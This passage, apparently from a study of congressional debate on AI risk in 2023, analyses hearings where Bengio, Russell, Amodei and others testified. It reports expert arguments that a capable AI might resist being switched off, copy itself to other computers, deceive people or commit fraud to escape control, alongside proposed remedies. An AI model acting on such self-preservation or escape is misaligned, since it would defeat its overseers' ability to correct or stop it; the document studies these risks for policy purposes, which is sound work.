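In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said he used to think human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, but now thought it was between a few years and a couple of decades away. He reported that Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thought the same. The short end of the range worried him most, because governments would probably need more than five years to prepare. That December, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio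 (2023) illustrated the pace of progress by reminding senators that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

Bengio began his argument about the danger by distinguishing an AI system's goal from its skill at reaching that goal. Greater skill does not by itself improve the goal, which people have to specify. He compared specifying a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, so the other party can follow the letter of the contract while defeating its purpose. He thought any lawmaker who had watched companies do this with a statute would recognise the problem.

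If a very capable system is given a goal that it can reach only by staying switched on, then staying on becomes a means to that goal, whether or not the designer intended this. This puts the system in conflict with anyone who tries to turn it off. Bengio wrote that this might sound like science fiction but was "sound and real computer science". Designers usually close a loophole only after something has gone wrong, and he feared that they might get only a few chances with superhuman AI.

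He also addressed the objection that a piece of code cannot hurt anyone in the physical world. He thought it would be hard to give a strong guarantee that a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account could not copy itself to other computers, make money by fraud or pay people to carry out tasks. This argument puts the burden of proof on people who think such a system would be safe, which is reasonable for a dangerous technology. But it gives a senator little basis for judging how likely the disaster is, and it depends on the assumption that someone has already built superhuman AI.

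Bengio gave the senators four points at which a government could intervene, because an AI needs certain conditions to do major harm:

- **Access** is about who may use a powerful system and under what supervision. Bengio pointed out that governments allow very few people to fly passenger jets.
- **Alignment** is about whether a system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values. He wanted a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe.
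- **Intellectual power** depends on algorithms, computing resources and data, all of which a regulator could monitor or restrict.
- **Scope of action** is what a system can affect. An AI that controls weapons can do far more damage than one that controls a building's heating.

Bengio asked for licences, independent audits and research into defences against a "rogue AI", an AI that escapes human control or that someone uses to do harm. He also wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

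Later, in reply to Blumenthal, Bengio said that by his calculations the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". The figure does not appear in his written testimony. He did not explain the calculation, and no senator asked him to. The figure is also hard to interpret without a starting probability, since a hundredfold cut would reduce a 10 per cent risk to one in 1,000 and a 1 per cent risk to one in 10,000. Bengio added that he also wanted countermeasures because regulation would not stop people who ignore the rules.

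Bengio took one of his warnings from the previous hearing. He told the senators that Altman had said there that "if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong". In the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman says that "it can go quite wrong". Americans often use "quite" to mean "very", so the difference is smaller than it may look to a British reader. But the new wording still made Altman's vague remark stronger, and Bengio made it more specific by quoting it straight after describing threats to democracy, national security and "our collective future".

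### Russell on control and recall

Russell had worked for a decade on what he called the problem of control, which is how people can keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing's answer from 1951: "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell said it was as if an alien civilisation had emailed to announce its arrival and humanity had sent an out-of-office reply, but he added that humanity was fortunately now back in the office.

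In the written version, he followed the joke with the full text of the extinction statement and noted that all three witnesses had signed it. He did not read the statement aloud, and no senator referred to it by name. Blumenthal came closest when he remarked that "many more" experts had mentioned the threat.

Russell explained the danger through the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Social media companies told their algorithms to maximise clicks, and in his view the algorithms learned to manipulate users to get them. A more intelligent system with a badly chosen objective might acquire resources, deceive people or prevent them from interfering. He thought chatbots raised a further problem. They learn by imitating human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or court someone, so a chatbot may acquire similar goals. Researchers cannot look inside it to find out whether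 it has. His example was a Microsoft chatbot that kept telling a New York Times journalist to leave his wife.

Russell had more doubts than many of his colleagues about the technology behind ChatGPT. He thought it was part of what AGI would require, but that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough without several conceptual breakthroughs. This did not reassure him, because breakthroughs can come suddenly. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same day.

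He conceded that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, so he proposed regulating behaviour that anyone could recognise. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists make biological weapons or defamed a real person, the government would force the company to withdraw it until the company could show that the system would never do so again. A company that did not understand its own system might never be able to show this, and could go out of business.

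Russell thought the threat would push private money towards safety, which no government could afford to fund on the same scale. He told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups. In writing, he gave a figure of $20 billion for the first three months of 2023, or about $6.7 billion a month.

A recall would come too late once a system had copied itself to computers its developers did not control, so Russell proposed two other measures. Developers would have to build in an off switch and activate it at the first sign of copying, and computers would eventually refuse to run any program that had not been proven safe. He admitted that the second measure would be a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

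### Elections first, superhuman AI later

Blumenthal began his first turn by citing Rutherford's mistake and Russell's email from the aliens, which he called "a siren blaring for everyone to hear and see". He warned of what AI would do unless people acted to control it, and said all the witnesses expected this unimaginably soon. He then asked about threats to the 2024 election.

As in May, he followed a dramatic warning with a more ordinary question, but this time he gave a reason. The election fell within the same period, he said, and there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". That suggests he was more worried about boring or losing his colleagues than about making them laugh. The witnesses spent the rest of his turn on deepfakes, watermarks and fake accounts.

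He raised superhuman AI only in the second round, after the other three senators had taken their turns. He said it made him think of a system that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that these were no longer science fiction and said, "You describe them in your testimony."

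They had not described all of these scenarios. Bengio had written about AI that might design biological weapons or manipulate elections, but none of the witnesses had written about the water supply. Blumenthal added that scenario himself and attributed it to them, so this is both a statement in his own voice and an attributed warning. The passage also doesn't describe extinction. A poisoned city would be a catastrophe, and terrorists could cause one without AI. In his examples, as in the witnesses' deeper fear, AI acts without a human order.

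Blumenthal also simplified the witnesses' views on timing, saying they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two to three years referred to biological weapons. He thought the risks from truly autonomous systems were further off, though perhaps not by much. Russell had written that it was very difficult to predict when anyone would find the missing pieces of AGI.

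Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were "within our reach as human beings", and whether a new agency should develop them. His questions assumed the danger was real, and neither he nor any other senator asked the witnesses how likely they thought extinction was, or what would change their minds. Amodei replied that regulators first had to be able to measure the risk, and that he worried about whether this could be done in time. Bengio wanted several allied countries to work on defences, in case one of them stopped being a democracy. Russell said nuclear engineers had gone from accepting a major accident every 10,000 years to accepting one every 10 million, and that AI researchers were only starting to acquire that kind of understanding.

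In his third turn, Blumenthal noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for the ability to copy themselves. "So, apparently you share the concern that these systems may get out of control," he told Amodei. He admitted that an AI spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science fiction", but asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down. Amodei supported requiring them. When Blumenthal mentioned Auto-GPT, Amodei said such programs were not yet very effective or dangerous but might be "a taste of the future".

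Blumenthal, Amodei and Bengio all used the phrase "science fiction" that day, in speech or in writing. Blumenthal had used it in May about chatbots and image generators, but now all three applied it to machines that escape human control or threaten humanity, and each insisted that the danger was serious. They evidently expected some listeners to find it far-fetched, but no one at the hearing called it that. The transcript records laughter only once, when Amodei's microphone was off and Hawley told him that everyone was eager to hear him.

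The next day, a summary from Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, listed elections first and rogue AI second. It included the passage about the virus and the water supply but not the word "extinction". His staff may have built the summary around his questions, none of which contained the word. Fear of ridicule is a weaker explanation, since the water supply is easier to mock than extinction.

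### Hawley's "true nightmare"

Hawley had described his own worst case in his opening statement, a few minutes after Blumenthal's. "You want to talk about a dystopia?" he asked. He told the audience to imagine AI controlled by one, two or three corporations acting as governments unto themselves, along with the United States and foreign governments. He called this "the true nightmare." His priorities for legislation were workers, children, consumers and national security.

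Hawley worried more about concentrated power than about the nightmares Blumenthal had just described, though he did not deny that AI might threaten human survival. He argued that Google, Microsoft and Meta had grown rich on social media and other services while Congress talked and passed nothing, and that the same companies were now behind AI. He was confident that AI would benefit them but much less confident that it would benefit the American people.

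He pursued this in his first turn by asking Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei did not remember exactly but accepted press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 per cent. Hawley said Microsoft owned close to 49 per cent of OpenAI. He asked whether Google would build Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into its search engine, where it could learn to hold people's attention and sell them things. Amodei said this was not currently happening and that Anthropic trained Claude to follow ethical principles. Hawley answered that ethics was "in the eye of the beholder", and that Google might consider it perfectly ethical to capture as much attention as possible.

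Bengio shared part of this worry. He wanted regulators to keep powerful AI from concentrating in the hands of "a few unelected individuals" or large profit-driven companies. But in Hawley's nightmare the companies can control what they build, and Russell and Bengio doubted that anyone could. Breaking up Google, or letting Americans sue it, might settle who owns a superhuman machine without making it easier to turn off.

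In his second turn, Hawley asked where companies made the chips that train AI, and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. Russell said that if China invaded the next day, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Amodei said that new American chip factories might take five to seven years, but repeated his forecast that some "very scary applications" were only two to three years away.

Hawley then brought up a Wall Street Journal article published that day about workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. They earned on average between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, which Hawley called "immoral labor exploitation". Amodei said that Anthropic's methods needed less of this work and that its contractors paid at least California's minimum wage.

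Hawley had complained about large technology companies for years, and he asked about AI in the same terms. Near the end, he also asked the witnesses their most open question of the day, which was to each name one or two things that Congress should do right now. Russell asked for an agency and compulsory recall, and Bengio for heavy investment in safety. Amodei wanted tests for everything from misinformation to AI that copies itself, in place by 2025 or 2026. Otherwise, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time". Hawley then asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data.

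### Deepfakes, scams and country music

Klobuchar, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee as it worked on election bills, asked how to stop voters from believing fake videos of candidates. She thought a small label at the end of a video would not be enough. Russell suggested a big red frame around any machine-generated image. Klobuchar also asked about criminals who imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money from her grandmother, about a federal right to control one's own name, image and voice, and about researchers' access to social media data. Bengio said penalties for counterfeiting people should be at least as high as those for counterfeiting money.

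Blackburn asked Russell about a federal privacy standard and whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. He said it was not. She then spoke for the musicians of Nashville. She said the singer Martina McBride had tried to build a country playlist on Spotify and had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Blackburn asked how artists could make a living if AI imitated their work or hid it.

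None of these questions concerned human survival, and each is easily explained by the senator's committee work or home state. Klobuchar and Blackburn might have avoided mentioning extinction because it sounded foolish, but they would probably have asked the same questions anyway.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the witnesses and committee members for their "substantive discussion of existential risks" in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). That praise is fair to Blumenthal and the witnesses. But the only other senator the group quoted was Hawley, and the remarks it quoted were about corporate power and whether the Senate would ever act.

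### Two signatories of the pause letter, and no question about it

Blumenthal dismissed a pause in passing, between Hawley's complaint about foreign labour and a question about national security. "Some of the experts have written that we should pause AI development," he said, and "I don't think it's going to happen." He described AI as a gold rush with few rules and few people to enforce them. His prediction that companies would not stop leaves open whether they should.

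Bengio and Russell, two of the witnesses, had signed the pause letter. He did not ask them about it, and they did not bring it up.

Blumenthal then asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell, who had visited China a month earlier, named Britain as the closest competitor. He said that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China and that developers there had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. In May Blumenthal had rejected a pause, arguing that adversaries were moving ahead. Russell's answer gave him some reason to doubt that, but neither man made the connection.

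### Nineteen lines of questioning

The four senators pursued 19 lines of questioning in nine turns, counted in the same way as for the May hearing. The count excludes Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause because he did not ask a question when he made it.

| Subject | Lines | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, incident reports and advice for Congress | 3 | Blumenthal (2), Hawley |
| Superhuman or uncontrolled AI | 2 | Blumenthal (2) |
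| Elections and deepfakes | 2 | Blumenthal, Klobuchar |
| Scams and impersonation | 2 | Klobuchar (2) |
| Privacy and payment for personal data | 2 | Blackburn, Hawley |
| Taiwan, China and other countries | 2 | Blumenthal, Hawley |
| Company ownership and power | 1 | Hawley |
| Workers in Kenya | 1 | Hawley |
| Music and other creative work | 1 | Blackburn |
| Researchers' access to platform data | 1 | Klobuchar |
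| The right to sue | 1 | Blumenthal |
| Openly released models | 1 | Blumenthal |

Two of the 19 lines of questioning concerned extinction, AGI, self-improving AI or a pause, about the same share as in May, when five of 39 did. Senators did not ask about these subjects more often with three signatories on the panel. However, the count does not reflect length, and Blumenthal's question about superhuman AI drew some of the longest answers of the afternoon.

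Blumenthal attributed four warnings to others. He credited the witnesses with scenarios of superhuman AI, and Amodei with the concern that systems might get out of control. The third warning was his sentence about extinction in the opening statement. The fourth was Russell's warning, which he passed on in his first question before turning to elections.

The larger change since May was that a senator stated the danger in his own voice. No senator had done so while questioning Altman, Marcus and Montgomery. In July, only after citing the experts, Blumenthal listed extinction among the dangers without crediting anyone and described in his own words what a superhuman AI might do. That order would fit the experts' authority having made him bolder, but he had also spent ten weeks reading and talking about the subject and may simply have become more worried. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn heard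 from the same three experts but did not state the danger, either in their own voice or by citing someone else.

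## Hearings and members without a panel of signatories

Blumenthal said "extinction" at a hearing whose panel included three signatories of the extinction statement. Three other committees discussed AI in 2023 without such a panel. The cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee met on 19 April, before Hinton left Google. The House Science Committee met on 22 June, three weeks after the extinction statement. The Senate Intelligence Committee met on 19 September and heard from Yann LeCun, who had publicly rejected the warning. A few members also wrote about the dangers of AI under their own names.

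### The pause letter at the Armed Services Committee

The April hearing was about using AI to improve military operations. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023), lists five senators and three witnesses. The witnesses were Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces; and Josh Lospinoso, who ran Shift5, a weapons cybersecurity company.

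Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the witnesses that "fairly well-respected AI experts and industry leaders" had recently called for a pause, "citing a risk to society". He did not name the letter that made this call, but Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* identified it as the Future of Life Institute's. The article dated the letter 12 April instead of 22 March.

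Rounds spoke respectfully of the signatories but disagreed with them. He thought "the greater risk" was to pause while America's near-peer competitors, by which he chiefly meant China, leapt ahead. He asked whether anyone could expect those competitors to pause too, and what would happen if only the United States slowed down. A witness would have had to reject the premise of these questions to say anything in the letter's favour.

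None of the witnesses supported a pause. Matheny thought an international pause would be "close to impossible" to verify, and that it was unclear how governments would use the time. He preferred to keep advanced chips from China and set safety rules that allies could copy. Sankar questioned what would be different "in five months and 29 days", except that America would have given away an advantage. Lospinoso called a pause impractical and expected adversaries to continue anyway.

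Sankar and Lospinoso both worked for companies that stood to gain from faster military spending on AI. Sankar had just urged the Pentagon to spend at least 5 per cent of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". But Matheny had no such product to sell, and his point about verification is serious.

But the witnesses were answering a broader proposal than the letter's. Rounds described a break from "developing our AI capabilities", whereas the letter proposed pausing only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Hawley made a similar mistake in May, Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him. Nobody corrected Rounds or raised the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and the loss of control.

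Matheny returned to the letter later, when Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what kept the witnesses up at night. Matheny feared that people would use AI to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses", probably with models stolen from American companies. He said the strongest argument for a pause was that those companies needed to improve their security. This argument concerned a catastrophic risk and answered Sankar's question about what would be different after six months. Nobody pursued it, and in his next turn Schmitt said that the country had "a tiger by the tail" and that there was not going to be a pause.

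Several people talked about survival, but they feared moving too slowly on AI. Schmitt said the armed forces had to engage with AI because it was "do or die quite literally". Sankar wanted the government to adopt AI "like our survival depends on it". Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat who chaired the hearing, said his biggest fear was fabricated words and images, including a fake declaration of war.

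### "I am not like a robot apocalypse guy"

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, arrived during a discussion of jobs and told the room, "I am not like a robot apocalypse guy or anything". He did not think that every job would disappear or that the robots were "going to be in charge". But he warned that AI might cause a greater disruption than the industrial revolution, and in less than a decade. That revolution had taken about 150 years, he said, and those years had brought world wars, communism and fascism.

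Peters's denial is better evidence of the giggle factor than anything in the two Judiciary hearings. He denied believing in a robot apocalypse before anyone had accused him of it. He seems to have expected that a senator who worried aloud about AI might sound like a believer, though he may also have just been stating his honest opinion. Either way, he treated belief in a machine takeover as something a sensible person would disown, six weeks before the extinction statement appeared.

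Rounds, a pilot, closed the hearing by describing AI for "folks back home". He contrasted it with an autopilot, which follows a course that a person has set. He suggested that AI would also decide how to get there "and where it wants to go". This is close to what Bengio and Russell would warn about in July, but Rounds offered it as an explanation and asked the witnesses to criticise it.

Sankar thought the picture was right "at the limit". He called the AI of the day "tools, not agents", but added that tools could become agents and that the industry was moving in that direction. Matheny called the systems "co-pilots in training" and wanted them to be licensed. Nobody asked what would happen if an AI system's goals conflicted with those of the people relying on it.

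The senators pursued 11 lines of questioning in eight turns, counted the same way as for the Judiciary hearings. Only Rounds's question about the letter concerned extinction, AGI, self-improving AI or a pause.

### The House Science Committee, three weeks after the extinction statement

Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House hearing, said its purpose was to find out how Congress could support innovation in AI "so that it advances our national interest". Matheny testified again, alongside Shahin Farshchi, an investor at Lux Capital; Clement Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had led work on algorithmic accountability at Twitter; and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

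The hearing lasted about two hours, and 16 members asked questions. According to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), nobody said the word "extinction" or mentioned either open letter.

Members could have read about the pause letter before the hearing in the House Science Committee's ten-page background paper. The paper included a short passage on long-term risks, after others on false information, bias and similar problems. The passage said that a "growing base of AI experts" feared the technology could "one day supersede human interests". It quoted the pause letter's central demand and named Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories, but did not mention the extinction statement, which was then 23 days old. The paper also suggested six overarching questions on subjects such as research funding, open-source software, education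 and China, but none on long-term risks.

Any member who wanted to raise the danger therefore had an attributed warning to read out. Only Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said anything similar. In her opening statement she listed misinformation, discrimination, cybersecurity and economic risks, then said that "some have even posited existential risks to the very nature of our society".

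Lofgren's warning was very faint. She attributed it to "some" without saying who they were or whether they knew anything about AI. Her use of "even" distanced her slightly from them, and the risk she described was to the nature of society, which could change completely without anyone dying. She then chose copyright as the "one concrete challenge" to discuss.

Lofgren asked about copyright, legal protection for outside researchers, licences and computing power. She said large models were to some extent black boxes and that "even the creators don't fully understand what they're doing". At the May hearing, Altman and several senators had favoured a licensing agency because powerful AI might be dangerous. But Lofgren feared that Congress knew too little to design a licence, and she was more comfortable with a register, which would let outsiders inspect the models.

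Matheny, who had published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007, was the witness most likely to have taken the subject further. He recommended to the committee research into how to design agents that will "persistently follow a set of values in all situations", which fairly summarizes what Russell calls the problem of control. He also wanted companies to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and he wanted chips to have built-in controls against models that lack safeguards.

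But he presented safety mainly as a commercial advantage. He said a serious accident could set back American AI as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and that government testing had helped the country's aircraft and drug makers win customers. This argument suited a hearing about innovation, and it let members support everything he proposed without considering whether AI might threaten human survival. No one asked him about that risk.

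Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, asked the witnesses which AI problems most needed global oversight. Chowdhury suggested looking for "the climate change of AI", meaning problems too big for one country or company to solve. Her examples were the integrity of information, democratic institutions, child sexual abuse material and radicalisation. The signatories of the extinction statement had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, problems that fit her definition well, but she did not include extinction among her examples. Stevens then asked which existing bodies or treaties could bring countries together.

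### Two references to *Terminator*

Two Republicans brought up science fiction, for different reasons. Darrell Issa of California, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for copyright, asked whether China could use AI to "patent everything" and leave inventors with nothing to claim. "I'm not looking at 2001: A Space Odyssey or Terminator," he told the witnesses. He was worried about the destruction of intellectual property and, like Peters, distanced himself from the far-fetched danger so that a nearer one would be taken seriously.

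Rich McCormick of Georgia began his turn by reading a statement about AI and national security, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it and joked that he was about to replace his legislative staff. Speaking for himself, he said he was worried about defence because he had "seen those documentaries like Terminator and Star Trek". He added that machines might "start outthinking us" and had the potential "to damage us", and asked what guardrails would keep people "not only employed but actually safe".

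This was the day's only question about machines that might outdo and harm people. McCormick used a joke and cited no expert, although the background paper had informed members that a growing number of AI experts were afraid. The joke gave him some of the protection a quotation would have, since he could have said he was laughing too if the witnesses had laughed at the idea. But it also gave them an easy way to dismiss the question.

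Chowdhury answered first. On jobs, she recommended retraining. On safety, she said that "Terminator type narratives" were "very, very far" away and that the harms to worry about were already happening. Her examples were patients denied medical care or insurance because of faulty models, and people of colour wrongly kept off a kidney transplant list by an algorithm. "We can't even figure out how to fix these now," she said.

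McCormick replied "Great, thanks" and asked about Taiwan's chip factories. Matheny answered, but no one on the panel added to what Chowdhury had said about safety.

Her examples are real harms, and a committee with limited time has good reason to begin with them. But they do not show that more dangerous machines are far off, and she gave no other evidence for that. A month later, Bengio told senators that human-level AI might be only a few years away. If Bengio had been on this panel, McCormick would have heard two experts disagree. Instead, one expert told him that his worry belonged in a film, and he did not pursue it.

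The choice of witnesses is only part of the explanation. The committee had called a hearing on innovation, and most members asked about subjects related to their own work or districts, such as community colleges, bus drivers, medicine and the fashion industry. Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, asked how AI might worsen child hunger, gun violence and inequality. Murdick thanked him for stepping back and said that "obsessing about a little gnat of a technology" was the wrong approach. Of roughly 36 lines of questioning, only McCormick's came close to the subject of human survival.

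### Obernolte's objection to "trustworthy" AI

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, presided over much of the hearing. Issa called him the most knowledgeable person about AI on the dais. During his own turn, Obernolte objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because he thought it gave AI human qualities. "It's just a piece of software," he said. He objected to calls for AI to share a country's values for the same reason, calling values "a human term" and asking what it would mean for AI to have them.

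Obernolte, speaking for himself, argued against the habits of thought that make a machine takeover easy to imagine, but he did not mention extinction. Matheny answered that engineers use "trust" in a plain sense, as when people trust a seat belt or an antilock brake that behaves as predicted and works safely in many conditions. Obernolte agreed that lawmakers could measure predictability and safety, but still thought the word "trust" misled people.

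His objection works well against the idea of robots that hate their makers. It is much weaker against the argument Bengio and Russell made in July, which requires only that a very capable system pursue a badly specified goal, and software can do that without feelings. Matheny's own proposal about agents and values could have led to this point, but neither man connected the two.

### LeCun at the Intelligence Committee

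LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, the first two signatories of the extinction statement, so he had as much scientific standing as they did. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing powerful models for others to download and adapt. Few witnesses could have given a senator stronger expert support for dismissing the danger. He testified alongside Benjamin Jensen, who taught at the Marine Corps University, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University.

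In the transcript of the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), no one mentioned extinction or either open letter in the opening statements, and neither did any of the first four senators to ask questions. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, pressed LeCun on his claim that openly sharing code and models would make AI safer and more widely available. Warner said this reminded him of social media companies that had promised to "democratize access" and work out the guardrails afterwards. He considered damage to trust in elections and in financial markets the two most immediate harms.

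Ding agreed with LeCun about openness for basic infrastructure but was less convinced that it was the best way to limit harm from specific, powerful models. Matheny had gone further at the House hearing. He wanted the largest models tested before release because, once they were out, "we're unable to take it back". Delangue had replied that secrecy would slow the United States more than China. The dispute matters a good deal if a model can help someone make a weapon, and members could follow it without taking a view on extinction.

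LeCun came closest to addressing the experts' warning when John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked why people could suddenly talk about nothing but AI when it had existed since 1956. LeCun answered that researchers had repeatedly thought a new idea would produce machines as intelligent as people, and "over and over again, the answer has been no". He said human-level intelligence was "still out of reach". Machines could beat people at narrow tasks, he said, but could not learn as efficiently as a person or even an animal, which was why nobody had a robot that could clear the table and fill the dishwasher.

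LeCun told Cornyn what machines could not do in September 2023, but not how long that would stay true. Bengio had told the Judiciary subcommittee in July that LeCun agreed with his estimate of a few years to a couple of decades. The two statements are compatible, but they would leave a listener with very different impressions. Cornyn did not ask for a date, and instead asked Ding why Congress should regulate AI itself and not just the industries that use it.

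Marco Rubio of Florida, the committee's senior Republican, expressed worry about AI without relying on an expert. He said that earlier technologies had helped people do things better, but that AI scared people because of "the threat of potentially replacing the human". He described a kind of machine learning that could learn from itself and "take on a life of its own", and then admitted, "I don't know how we hold it back."

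Like Blumenthal in May, Rubio soon moved from talking about AI replacing people to talking about it replacing workers, giving the example of the screenwriters and actors then on strike in Hollywood.

But Rubio was most troubled by whether a country could ever "afford to limit" AI, because the United States might lose by keeping humans in charge if an enemy let an AI general make decisions at machine speed. He also asked whether an authoritarian government might start a war because its flawed AI had advised that the moment was right. Jensen called this a real concern, though he thought good models might also steady leaders in a crisis. Rubio had described a catastrophic risk in his own words, and the witnesses treated it as an ordinary question about defence.

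### Lieu, Sherman and Murphy

Ted Lieu, the only sitting member of Congress to sign the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, was the last to ask questions at the House hearing in June. By signing, he gave the warning in his own voice, but together with several hundred scientists and executives. He had already written alone about his worries in "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out", an essay published by The New York Times in January 2023, which called for regulation and opened with a paragraph by ChatGPT.

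At the hearing, Lieu introduced himself as "a recovering computer science major". He asked whether OpenAI could ever make a profit, and how America could keep its lead if companies gave their models away. He also asked whether the government should require its contractors to use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. Matheny effectively said yes, and also wanted cloud providers with federal contracts to impose safety tests on their customers.

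Lieu did not mention extinction, and nobody mentioned his signature. He had publicly signed the warning only three weeks earlier, so fear of ridicule is a poor explanation for his silence. He may have thought these witnesses could tell him little about the danger, or wanted to use his five minutes on something Congress could act on soon.

Brad Sherman, another California Democrat, had used much stronger language before the 2023 warnings, when there was no extinction statement to cite. In the previous Congress, he submitted a document titled "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species" to *Trustworthy AI*, a House Science Committee hearing on the risks of AI. The contents list of the hearing record names him as its author.

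The clearest case of mockery involved Chris Murphy, Blumenthal's fellow Democratic senator from Connecticut. In late March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to do this, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then offered the knowledge to anyone who asked. He warned, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

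AI researchers answered quickly, and some ridiculed Murphy. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told him that his description was dangerously misinformed and that "every sentence is incorrect". Murphy was right that nobody had written chemistry into ChatGPT rule by rule, but the program had not decided to study it. As LeCun explained to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, developers train language models to "fill in the blanks" in text, and a model trained on enough writing about chemistry will learn some chemistry.

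Murphy had cited no expert and had not mentioned extinction. His critics attacked his account of how the software worked, so the episode shows that a member risked ridicule by explaining AI without help. They might not have laughed at a senator who described the software correctly and was still afraid. A sentence from Hinton or Bengio might have protected Murphy just because it would have been accurate.

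## September to November 2023: the first AI Insight Forums

AI researchers had publicly corrected Murphy after he posted about ChatGPT. At an AI Insight Forum, a senator could be wrong about AI, or afraid of it, with no camera in the room. Schumer gave other reasons for the forums when he announced them on 21 June at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said that Congress had long experience of labour, health care and defence but was in many ways starting from scratch on AI, and that even experts weren't sure which questions policymakers should ask (CSIS, 2023). Members at a hearing each have five minutes to ask about different issues, and he thought that by the time Congress acted in that way, "AI will have evolved into something new". He wanted experts who disagreed to sit around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months". The committees would still hold hearings and lead the work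 on legislation.

His Republican partners had their own aims. Young told the Associated Press he wanted Congress to act, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require" (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Rounds, whose wife had died of cancer two years earlier, hoped AI would lead to medical technologies that save lives.

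### The dispute over closed doors

The reasons Schumer gave in June do not explain why he kept out the press, since a televised round table could have had the same guests and lasted just as long. He had even promised "an open process", although he seems to have meant that many kinds of people would take part. He came closer to giving a reason on 13 September, after the first forum, when he told reporters that the guests had "talked to each other unvarnished" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

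Hawley refused to attend. He called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and asked why senators would invite monopolists to advise Congress on "how to help them make more money" and then shut out the public. He and Blumenthal had held an open hearing on AI legislation the day before. Warren, who did attend, asked why even the press could not come in. Miller also recorded complaints that the format was "muzzling" senators.

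The two senators' objection matters particularly for warnings of extinction. If a company head tells senators in private that AI could end civilisation and then proposes a remedy, outsiders cannot check whether the remedy would also hurt the company's competitors. A public hearing allows that check, and Hawley had questioned Amodei at the July hearing about who owned Anthropic.

Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso and attended the seventh forum, gave the fullest defence of secrecy. He told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that closed doors had kept the discussion focused and informed. He believed the senators who came wanted to learn and that nobody was after what Lazzaro called a "partisan zinger TV moment", and he was surprised by how strong their questions were. His account is limited evidence of how senators discussed catastrophe, because he was a guest with a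 company of his own and the session he described was about explaining AI systems' decisions.

Secrecy kept opponents from using a senator's question about extinction in a television advertisement, but it also kept the senator from getting credit with worried voters for asking. A senator who mostly feared losing standing in the Senate was not much safer than at a hearing, because colleagues were still in the room, and Capps counted about 80 congressional staffers taking notes at his session. The secrecy was also imperfect, because guests talked to reporters, sometimes anonymously.

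None of this made much difference on 13 September, because the visiting senators could not ask questions. That forum therefore provides no evidence of whether privacy made them bolder, but it does provide imperfect evidence of what the guests chose to tell them.

### Who came on 13 September

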